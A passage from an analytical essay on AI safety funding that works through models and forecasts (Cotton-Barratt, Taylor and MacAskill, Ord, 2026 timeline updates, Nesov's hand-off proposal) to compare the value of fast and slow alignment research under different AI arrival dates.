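The second model makes almost the opposite assumption about other people. Here, work attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until someone needs the solution. Anyone who increases the work done so far by 1 percent leaves the total 1 percent higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is small or large, so the amount of future work no longer matters. What matters is the work already done, *h*:

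*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)].

The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much past work as early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that work on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, and that people working on later AI should put a lot of effort into attracting further work. For a small theory group, that could mean writing up open problems for outsiders before trying to prove the next theorem.

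### Changing the numbers

In 2015, as Cotton-Barratt noted, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. Opinion has since changed a great deal. Ord's current forecast, with a median of 2038, gives transformative AI about the same chance of arriving by 2035 as in the following 50 years. Setting the probability ratio to 1 raises the result of the direct-work model from 3.3 to 15 and that of the growth model from 0.66 to 3. With the other estimates unchanged, both models now make work on early AI more valuable, so their original disagreement depended on the assumption that early AI was unlikely.

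The resource ratio matters just as much in the direct-work model. The five estimates of it ranged from 1.4 to 30. The table gives *v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) for several values of the resource ratio, with relevance held at 1.5. Work on early AI is worth more where *v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) is above 1.

| Probability of early AI relative to later AI | Resource ratio 1.4 | Resource ratio 3 | Resource ratio 10 | Resource ratio 30 |
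|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 15 | 45 |

At the original probability, the answer reverses once later AI gets less than about three times the resources of early AI. At even odds, early AI remains the better target even with equal resources, because today's work is more relevant to it. The estimates disagreed so much that combining the lowest for every ratio gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one colleague's guesses for another's could change the conclusion, and that a different assumption about diminishing returns might change it substantially.

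Cotton-Barratt's method works with dates other than 2035, which is not much use as a cut-off for a funder deciding today between three-year and ten-year projects. We can instead compare AI that arrives at the end of 2030 with AI that arrives at the end of 2040. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical AI safety workforce at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If the workforce keeps doubling every three years, the total work done by 2040 will be about ten times the total done by 2030. If it stopped growing in 2025, the ratio would be only about two.

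With relevance still at 1.5, a funder with a growing field should aim at 2030 unless AI is at least 15 times as likely to arrive in 2040. With a static field, the threshold is three times. These high thresholds make it harder to justify slow projects, because an agenda that can't finish by 2030 helps only in the later scenario, where the same amount of useful work does less to raise the chance of success. To compete, it has to be much more valuable per unit of effort, or the fast work has to be unable to reach some required minimum in time.

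### Leverage and the value of the future

Taylor and MacAskill compare the timelines by leverage alone, leaving aside how probable each one is. Their deadline is the full automation of AI research by AI, not transformative AI, and they consider three possible dates for it: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The short timeline now has less than fifteen months left.

Taylor and MacAskill calculate the impact of work against AI takeover by multiplying how much it reduces the risk of takeover by how good the future would be, on average, if AI did not take over. They argue that preventing a takeover is worth less if people would then ruin the future in some other way. Cotton-Barratt's simplified models don't include the quality of the future because they count every averted catastrophe equally.

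They estimate the value of a future without takeover as the chance that it passes four tests, each conditional on passing the earlier ones. Their estimates for the short and middle timelines are as follows.

| Test | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
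| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic about the future than Taylor, mainly because he sets a stricter standard for good values. But the choice of timeline depends only on the ratio between the columns. The future is worth about 30 percent more on the middle timeline than on the short one by Taylor's estimates, and about 50 percent more by MacAskill's. Both men rank the long timeline below the middle one, largely because they expect China to have more influence by then and think extreme concentration of power is more likely if China dominates.

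The 30 to 50 percent difference means that someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the middle timeline would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the short one to achieve the same value. This compares only leverage, so a funder still has to account for how likely each timeline is. If full automation is four times as likely around 2035 as by the end of 2027, the reduction on the short timeline has to be five to six times as large as the one on the middle timeline.

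### The weakest estimates

Taylor and MacAskill explain their estimates in the appendix, where they describe several as "illegible guesses". Most of the middle timeline's advantage comes from the two least certain rows, on values and on reflection. If these rows were the same on both timelines, the advantage would shrink from 30 to about 4 percent for Taylor, and from 50 to about 6 percent for MacAskill. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Making only that row equal would reduce the advantage to about 19 percent for Taylor and 30 percent for MacAskill.

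The main text of the note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason the short timeline scores worse, but in the table that row raises the value of the middle timeline by only 5 to 8 percent. Milder concentration, with power in the hands of perhaps a hundred people, also lowers the estimates for good values, which may explain part of the mismatch. For 2045, Taylor's four probabilities multiply to 0.157, but the note gives 0.14, which overstates how much worse the long timeline is. This error doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

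Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the short timeline first. They see their main contribution as the idea that the calculation should include the value of the future. That idea is sound, but the estimates are too uncertain for an advantage of 30 to 50 percent to determine where a funder puts its money.

The larger gap is that the calculation needs both the value of the future and the achievable reduction in risk, but Taylor and MacAskill give numbers only for the first and discuss the second in words. They expect the short timeline to offer more good opportunities, because the risk is higher and governments will have had less time to spend money on it. But on the longer timelines, people concerned about the risk have more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which supports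 much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year.

### Why money and labour might aim at different dates

From these considerations, Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years. They think direct work by experienced researchers does best near the short end of that range and funding near the long end, because money takes time to turn into useful research. New organisations and researchers need time to get started, so it would be difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well on a short timeline. A longer timeline would give funders more time to expand, and possibly a period in which they could use large numbers of AI systems to do research while those systems were about as capable as people and under human control.

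Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule gives a rough estimate of the missing half. If the technical workforce keeps doubling every three years, the total work done by the end of 2035 will be about six times the total by the end of 2027. An extra unit of useful work would then reduce risk about six times as much on the short timeline, far above the break-even ratio of 1.3 to 1.5. A researcher who is already trained and working can do that extra work, so Taylor and MacAskill's advice about direct work holds up well on this assumption. But if the four-to-one odds above are right, the two timelines are about equally good targets.

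A funder has to allow for how much useful work a dollar buys. Counting leverage alone, a funder should aim at the middle timeline only if a dollar buys less than a fifth to a quarter as much useful work before the end of 2027 as it would for 2035. If the workforce stopped growing in 2025, the threshold is 60 to 70 percent. A grant to recruit and train someone new could easily fall below a quarter, as with the invented theory group that spent nine months looking for a mathematician, but a grant that frees an experienced researcher from teaching might not. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend quickly, but a donor with $200,000 and a capable researcher ready to start may not have that problem.

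If a funder does aim at 2035, a five-year protected bet becomes much more attractive. A project that starts now and runs on schedule would finish in 2031, leaving about four years for people to adopt its results. A project that takes eight years, Wentworth's earlier estimate, would leave only about one year, so even the middle timeline gives the slowest agendas little room for delay.

A funder who aims at a later date must still decide when to spend the money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how quickly funders should spend their capital. They recommended at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent, at a time when funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3 percent. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best rate never exceeded 5 percent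 a year, even with an aggressive timeline. This disagreement matters less for a long serial project than for most grants. If the project's first stage takes three years, a foundation can't save the money until 2034 and expect the same result.

### When early work can't change the outcome

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney responds to Taylor and MacAskill with a longer list of reasons on each side. Delaney leans slightly towards early scenarios and suggests focusing on a date around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. On Ord's forecast that would be about 2033, much closer to Taylor and MacAskill's middle timeline than to their short one.

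Delaney argues for acting on shorter timelines partly because that plan is easier to change. A funder who plans for short timelines can still switch to slower work if AI turns out to be further away, but one who has committed to slow work can't get the years back if AI arrives sooner than expected. He makes an exception for work that needs a long series of steps, since nobody can rush through all of them at the end. This exception covers the best-justified long-horizon agendas, which lose a year of possible progress for every year that funders wait.

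Delaney also points out that a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe can favor focusing on either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and should then prepare for those. But someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive mainly if timelines are long, and might achieve more by improving the chances there than by adding effort to a nearly hopeless early scenario.

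This second case assumes that success follows an S-shaped curve, where extra effort helps most when the odds are near even. On the standard version of that curve, effort that raises a 50 percent chance of success by one percentage point would raise a 10 percent chance by only about 0.36 points. If early AI left a 10 percent chance of success and later AI a 50 percent chance, the same effort would do nearly three times as much good in the later scenario. Under the logarithmic rule, work is always worth most where the total is smallest, so switching between the two assumptions can reverse the answer even if the forecast stays the same.

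The logarithmic rule suits someone who has no idea how hard alignment is, but many people in this debate have a definite view. Wentworth's doubts about engineering without theory, for example, imply that a few more years of testing models can't help much if AI comes soon. Someone who shares those doubts can consistently fund slow work even while thinking early AI quite likely.

### Two kinds of neglect

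Both calculations give extra credit to problems that get little work, which can happen for different reasons. Preparation for early AI will get little total work because time runs out, however popular it is. A slow agenda may get little because most people in today's field prefer other projects. A funder who considers only how much time each timeline allows will give too much weight to the first kind of neglect and may miss the second.

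Which timeline is more neglected may also have changed since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that later AI had received three times as much past work as early AI. If the field has since turned to current models, early AI may now have the larger share. If early AI has received three times as much work as later AI, the growth model at even odds would give 0.33, meaning that work on later AI would be three times as valuable. Delaney suggests measuring how the safety community currently divides its effort between timelines, and without that figure nobody can update the growth model properly.

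The effect can look much larger for a single agenda. A third mathematician increases a two-person theory group's yearly work by half, but a 600-person technical field's by less than a fifth of one percent. If the group's problem is a separate one and the logarithmic rule applies to it, the same salary improves the odds of solving it far more. The rule may fail here for the same reason it can fail for early AI. If the agenda needs at least a hundred researcher-years, three people can supply only about 27 by the end of 2035. Paying for the third mathematician would then make sense only if she is likely to attract many others, or if AI can do much of the remaining work.

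## Ord's argument for planning under broad timelines

Cotton-Barratt, Taylor and MacAskill divide the future into early and late scenarios and ask which one additional work should focus on. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He writes mostly for people who already work on AI risk, and he suspects that they underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results.

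### Disagreement among experts

In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. Such confidence would mean thinking that people with estimates outside the range are very unlikely to see the question more clearly, but when equals disagree, the other person sees it more clearly about half the time.

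Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then, and his median was 2030. Ord points out that almost anyone who hears this forecast summed up as "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

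The weakest part of Ord's argument is its assumption that forecasters are equally reliable. A researcher who has seen unpublished results inside an AI company has some reason to discount the forecasts of people who haven't. But the conclusion holds even with considerable discounting. Erdil's forecast puts half of its probability after 2045, so someone who gives it a weight of only one in four should still put at least an eighth of their own probability there.

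Ord also warns officials not to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until the change is already happening.

### How much better a slow project has to be

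After writing *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, Ord thought AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks this argument is weaker than it looks. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and reach readers. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. To match something he could finish at once, it would have to be only 1.25 times as valuable before accounting for that risk.

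The same reasoning applies to a grant. If a late project is worth nothing and the alternative produces its benefit almost immediately, a slow project with survival probability *s* has to be 1/*s* times as valuable as the fast one. The value of *s* comes from the forecasts. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28 percent in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later. For his own forecast he gives only a few points, roughly 10 percent within three years, 20 percent within five and 50 percent by 2038. This table's estimates for him are linear interpolations between those points.

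| The project pays off by | Survival (Ord) | Required multiple (Ord) | Survival (Kokotajlo) | Required multiple (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 90% | 1.1 | 72% | 1.4 |
| January 2033 | 72% | 1.4 | 37% | 2.7 |
| January 2037 | 56% | 1.8 | 24% | 4.2 |

The two medians are eight years apart, but choosing one over the other changes how good a project due in January 2033 must be by a factor of about two. If a funder can't tell whether a theory group's work is worth twice or four times as much as a set of model tests, they will learn more from studying the group than from refining the forecast.

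The relevant date in the table is when the work starts to protect people. If a group completes a theorem in 2033 and developers need two years to adopt it, that date is 2035. Most fast projects also take time. If the alternative pays off in January 2029, it could also come too late, and on Kokotajlo's forecast a project due in January 2033 has to be about 1.9 times as good (0.72/0.37) to match it.

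Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He offers no data for this, but remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. On his own forecast, an option delayed by five to ten years needs to be only 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as the alternative to remain best. If gaps of several times are common, slow options should remain best more than half the time. His lower guess may reflect another point he raises, that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work today, in some cases by more than the deadline lowers the value of slow work. On Kokotajlo's forecast, an option with the same delay must be about two to nearly four times as good, so fewer slow options should remain best.

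Most of Ord's examples of slow projects with very large payoffs are projects that grew over time. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, he had no idea what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded, and he doesn't say how many similar projects failed. They also resemble recruitment more than research, so few theory groups could expect their efforts to be multiplied as much.

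### The forecasts of November 2026

New evidence has appeared since Ord and Kokotajlo made these forecasts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

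Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of what Anthropic withheld also had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first event they forecast is a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second event is AI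 that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they gave this a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Only the second event is close enough to the one in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast to use in updating the table. The first could come well before Ord's transformative AI. Ord has suggested that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to gain the experience that senior jobs require.

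The November figures cover only the period before 2028. One way to extend them is to assume that if AI of this kind has not arrived by then, it will not arrive in 2028 either, and Kokotajlo's earlier forecast applies from January 2029. Leaving out 2028 makes the required multiples slightly too low.

| The project pays off by | Multiple if the chance before 2028 is 35% | Multiple if it is 50% | Multiple if it is 65% |
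|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| January 2033 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| January 2037 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

At even odds, a project due in January 2033 now has to be nearly four times as good as one that produces results immediately, but still only about 1.9 times as good as one due in January 2029. Extra risk in the next year reduces the value of both later projects in the same proportion, since neither will be ready by then. Under the new forecasts, a funder therefore has more reason to prefer work that finishes within months over longer projects, but no new reason to prefer two-year grants to six-year ones. The second conclusion assumes that the forecast after 2028 is unchanged. A funder who also expects AI to come sooner after 2028 has more reason to prefer the shorter grant.

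Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought shorter timelines were right but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows and equally bad if it fails when things take longer.

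These updates are not independent. All three respond to the same METR investigation, which Lifland and colleagues call their single biggest source. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post. A funder should count the updates as closer to one new piece of evidence than to three.

The forecasts have also been unstable. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think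 it is. They have not settled on an explanation for the error. Their different methods, applied to much the same evidence, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A surprise that large suggests that the earlier forecast was too narrow, which is Ord's complaint about forecasts in general. It doesn't show that his median is right. That median was still 2038 in July, before METR's findings, which should probably bring it forward. A funder who is unsure whom to believe can mix the forecasts, as Ord suggests, by averaging the survival probabilities and then taking 1/*s*. Averaging the dates instead would hide the chance that AI comes very late. Equal weight on Ord's forecast and the even-odds version of the November forecast gives required multiples of about 1.4 for January 2029, 2 for January 2033 and 2.8 for January 2037.

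### How alignment work divides between fast and slow

Neglect could make extra work on slow research two or three times as valuable as extra work on fast research. Under the 1/*x* rule from the previous section, the value of extra work on an area is inversely proportional to the amount of work it already receives. Suppose that slow and fast research are equally promising apart from the deadline. If the required multiple is 2, slow research should grow as long as it gets less than a third of the total effort. The limit falls to 27 percent for a required multiple of 2.7, 19 percent for 4.2, and 14 percent for 6.

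Nobody seems to have measured how AI safety work is divided between short and long timelines, and informed people disagree about which gets too much. Ord believes that governments do too little to prepare for early AI. He thinks the people already working on AI risk are preparing for it heavily, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it, though he admits the full range of their work is hard to know. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, came to nearly the opposite view. According to the summary of his review, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and people undervalue non-technical work suited to short timelines.

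Dickens's figures are mostly about policy. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. The summary also gives a quick estimate that work to put safety ideas into practice gets less than 10 percent as much money as all the research. He says research works best on long timelines, because ideally people would spend 10 to 20 years building a consensus before campaigning for it. He also thinks technical research is considerably better funded than policy work. However, he made no serious attempt to measure either and didn't separate fast technical research from slow.

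Ord and Dickens could therefore both be right. Policy researchers may be writing for a distant future while technical researchers concentrate on current models. If so, a funder could correct both imbalances by moving policy money towards advocacy and technical money towards theory.

Staff numbers give a rough idea of how neglected slow technical research would have to be. There were about 600 technical safety staff in 2025, so a 27 percent share is about 160 people. Kosoy's group accounts for very little of that. If all the long-horizon groups employ 30 people between them, slow research gets 5 percent of the labour and the 1/*x* rule gives it a multiple of 19, which is enough for any date in either table. If they employ 200, the multiple is 2, which is too little for a project due in January 2033 on Kokotajlo's forecast. Counting their staff would take a few weeks and could change a funder's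 decision more than another revision of the timelines.

### The case for mathematical research

Manheim defended mathematical safety research in 2023, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, once its most prominent advocate, said that timelines were too short for it to have much impact. Manheim accepted that the work was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years. His main reply was that the research helps before it is finished. Many researchers who study machine learning systems are investigating problems that theorists identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have influenced policy discussions at AI companies. He conceded that these connections may be more conceptual than direct.

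Even a modest early benefit of this kind lowers the required multiple. Suppose that a quarter of an agenda's value comes from clearer ideas that other people can use almost at once, and the rest depends on finishing in time. With a survival probability of 37 percent, the agenda keeps 53 percent of its full value, and the required multiple falls from 2.7 to 1.9. But the benefit has to come from new theory, because most of the influential ideas Manheim has in mind already exist and don't depend on funding more mathematicians.

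He also argued that mathematicians have few better uses for their time. If they were equally good at experiments on language models, short timelines would be a reason to switch, but most are not. On the figures above, a mathematician who would be only a third as productive in experimental work should stay in theory even if her theoretical work takes until January 2033. This argument is more useful to a researcher choosing a career than to a foundation choosing a grant, because the foundation can instead fund somebody who is already good at experiments. Manheim answered that research on language models no longer had a severe shortage of funds. That may have been true in 2023, but a funder would need to check whether it still is.

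He also argued that people who say only a few years are left usually assume that governments will fail to gain more time. If timelines really are that short, he added, every approach becomes less likely to work, including the fast ones. Under the 1/*s* rule, an early deadline reduces the value of the fast project as well, so comparing the slow project with a fast one at full value understates the slow project's relative value.

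*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* applies this point to an extreme case. If a researcher is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no near-term approach can reduce the danger, then a fast project is worth nothing, and a slow one is worth more even if it is very unlikely to finish. The argument is conditional, and its author doesn't believe the premise. Someone replied that nobody could be justified in believing it, since people had hardly tried any near-term approaches.

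The argument still has some force for a funder who merely doubts the near-term approaches. Let *c* be the chance that the fast kind of work can help at all. To match a fast project in expected value, the slow project must be *c*/*s* times as valuable as a fast one that works. If *c* is 50 percent and *s* is 37 percent, the required multiple is about 1.4 instead of 2.7. If *c* is 20 percent, the multiple is about 0.5, so the slow project could be the better choice even if it were worth only slightly more than half as much as a successful fast one. However, somebody who thinks alignment is too hard for quick methods will often doubt the slow ones too. If *c* is 50 percent and slow work also has only a 50 percent chance of being the right kind, the two doubts cancel and the multiple returns to 2.7.

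### When neglect is a bad sign

People may avoid a research area because they have looked at it and think it won't work. If long-horizon agendas receive a tenth as much effort as current-model research but are also a tenth as likely to succeed, the advantage from neglect disappears. A funder who considers only how few people work in an area will overestimate what another grant can achieve.

The reasons people give for leaving help to distinguish the two cases. MIRI's change of priorities and Yudkowsky's objection, as Manheim reported it, were both about time. The survival probability already accounts for that objection, so treating their departure as further evidence against the research would count the same deadline twice. Their departure also leaves fewer people in the field, and this neglect is most useful to a funder with longer timelines, who doesn't share their reason for leaving.

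Other evidence counts directly against the agendas. Wentworth has fallen behind his own schedule, which is some sign that his problem is harder than he thought, regardless of when transformative AI arrives. Kosoy's unsuccessful appeal for a third researcher is harder to interpret, because donors may have doubted her approach, expected transformative AI too soon for the work to help, or never seen the request. Funders who decline such a grant could make the next decision easier by recording why.

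### What a slowdown would change

People can try to delay the deadline, which the survival table treats as outside funders' control. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and hoped to gain an extra year or two. A one-year delay makes every date in the forecast one year later, so a project due in January 2033 gets the survival probability that a project due in January 2032 would have had without the delay. The table applies this to Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, with estimates for the years between the points that Ord reports.

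| The project pays off by | Multiple with no delay | Multiple with a one-year delay | Multiple with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| January 2033 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| January 2037 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Two extra years raise the chance that a project due in January 2033 finishes in time from 37 to about 50 percent, which increases its expected value by about a third. On the even-odds version of the November forecast, that project gains a similar amount, from about 26 to 35 percent, but a project due in January 2029 would go from even odds to near certainty if the slowdown began immediately. When most of the danger is in the next year or so, a short delay helps projects that take two or three years the most.

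The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described embedding outside evaluators in the company as part of its commitment to pacing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, by late November OpenAI had published figures on how its early-stage training had improved over time and proposed using them to measure the industry's pace. OpenAI and Google had also released new models.

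None of this is a measured slowdown. METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast covers a year that was mostly over when Amodei wrote, so it can't show whether his appeal had any effect. A funder could reasonably give a two-year delay some probability without relying on it. If that probability is 25%, the required multiple for a project due in January 2033 falls from 2.7 to about 2.5, which would change the decision only for a grant that was already close to the threshold.

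## Nesov's proposal that AI systems finish long-horizon research

The required multiples above assume that a project is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. In April 2025, Vladimir_Nesov gave a reason why unfinished theory might keep some value, even if people would have needed decades to complete it.

Nesov's argument starts from the possibility that AI able to do alignment research will arrive while people can still influence the outcome. Somebody will then have to decide what the AI should work on. They can best compare lines of research, and direct the AI towards them, when people already understand those lines fairly well. If people have worked out very little, they will have to rely on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress made in the last years or even months before that point is therefore useful, because it improves the instructions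 people can give.

Nesov thinks this argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory. It matters less for interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and AI control (methods for using AI safely even if it is misaligned), which are more likely to have practical uses soon. He also says the argument doesn't depend on giving long timelines a significant probability. Kabir Kumar replied that a more accurate title would be that under short timelines, the value of long-horizon research is in prompting future AIs.

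The argument needs at least four premises:

1. AI becomes good at theoretical research early enough to finish the work and for developers to adopt it before the point of no return.
2. Someone with access to that AI, and with enough computing power, decides to use it on the agenda.
3. The AI does better with the unfinished human work than it would have done from scratch.
4. People can rely on the results, either because they can trust the AI or because they can check what it produces.

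### How much time a head start saves

Suppose an agenda needs 20 years of human work, in sequential steps, and people complete three years of it before handing it to AI. If the AI works at ten times human speed, it finishes the remaining 17 years of work in 1.7 years. It would have needed two years to do all the work itself, so the three years of human work bring the result forward by 0.3 years, or less than four months. At twice human speed, the AI needs 8.5 years instead of ten, so the human work saves a year and a half.

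Early work therefore saves the most time when AI is slow, but a slow AI may not finish before the deadline anyway. The table assumes that the point of no return has a constant chance of arriving each year after the hand-off. Each cell gives the figure with the three-year head start, then the figure without it.

| Speed of the AI | Years to finish | Chance of finishing at 10% yearly risk | Chance of finishing at 50% yearly risk |
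|---|---|---|---|
| Twice human speed | 8.5 / 10 | 41% / 35% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Ten times human speed | 1.7 / 2 | 84% / 81% | 31% / 25% |

The head start never adds more than about six percentage points, and better guidance could add more. Suppose an AI starting from nothing has a 30 percent chance of producing a theory that is correct and relevant to real systems, and good guidance raises this to 50 percent. At ten times human speed and a 50 percent yearly risk, the head start alone raises the overall chance of success from 7.5 to about 9 percent, while better guidance alone raises it to 12.5 percent.

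Checking the results may matter even more, because AI can't speed up checking that only people can do. If such checking takes 1.7 of the remaining 17 years, the fast AI needs about 1.5 years for everything else, for a total of 3.2 years. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the work would take 1.7 years. Early research that halved the checking time would save 0.85 years, nearly three times what the three years of ordinary progress saved.

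These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any fast AI. A group that expects to hand its work to such an AI should spend less time proving the next theorem and more time finding out which approaches are hopeless and how to recognise a correct answer. Another reply to Nesov has a similar conclusion, that the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work.

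### Who would run the agenda

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the proposal works only if AI agents actually pursue the research. He expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what large numbers of agents worked on, or to let the agents decide. An agenda that those leaders don't respect would probably get no agents, wasting the work already done on it. He concluded that researchers should focus on being credible and having a widely accepted account of how their work would help. They should also be ready to supervise AI agents, since companies may want to hire experts for that, and should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes it cheap. He noted that some of this advice conflicts, because a large engineering project can be a good way to earn credibility.

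Wentworth, whose own agenda might be handed off to AI systems, thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would decide what the AI works on. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others and none kept its best models private for long, so outside researchers could buy access and set the AI to work on whatever they liked. Only one company would need to sell its models for this to be possible. He thought theorists should learn to use AI systems well as researchers and needn't worry much about winning over executives.

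Lucas Teixeira answered that companies have a large advantage in computing power and would use more of it for their own research once AI could automate that research. Outsiders would have access to the models but could not compete. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might also stop selling their best models, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks, or might sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, a company's 90-day lead could mean a huge difference in ability.

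Releases in 2026 support parts of both positions. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that week, along with the model's results on open problems in mathematics and computer science. That fits Wentworth's picture. But OpenAI's most striking mathematical results of the autumn came from another model, which it did not release. On 8 September, it published that model's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. In October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working towards a responsible release but had given no date. The model was still not public in late November, nearly twelve weeks after the Navier-Stokes announcement, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*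 (2026) appeared.

At ten times human speed, AI systems would do two and a half years of human research in three months. Even on a 20-year agenda, waiting that long for access would cancel most of the three-year head start in the example.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo Research can use selected models that the public can't. The four organizations are there to assess or improve the alignment of OpenAI's own models, so the agreements don't help a mathematician with an independent agenda, but they suggest that Jurkovic was right about the value of credibility with the companies.

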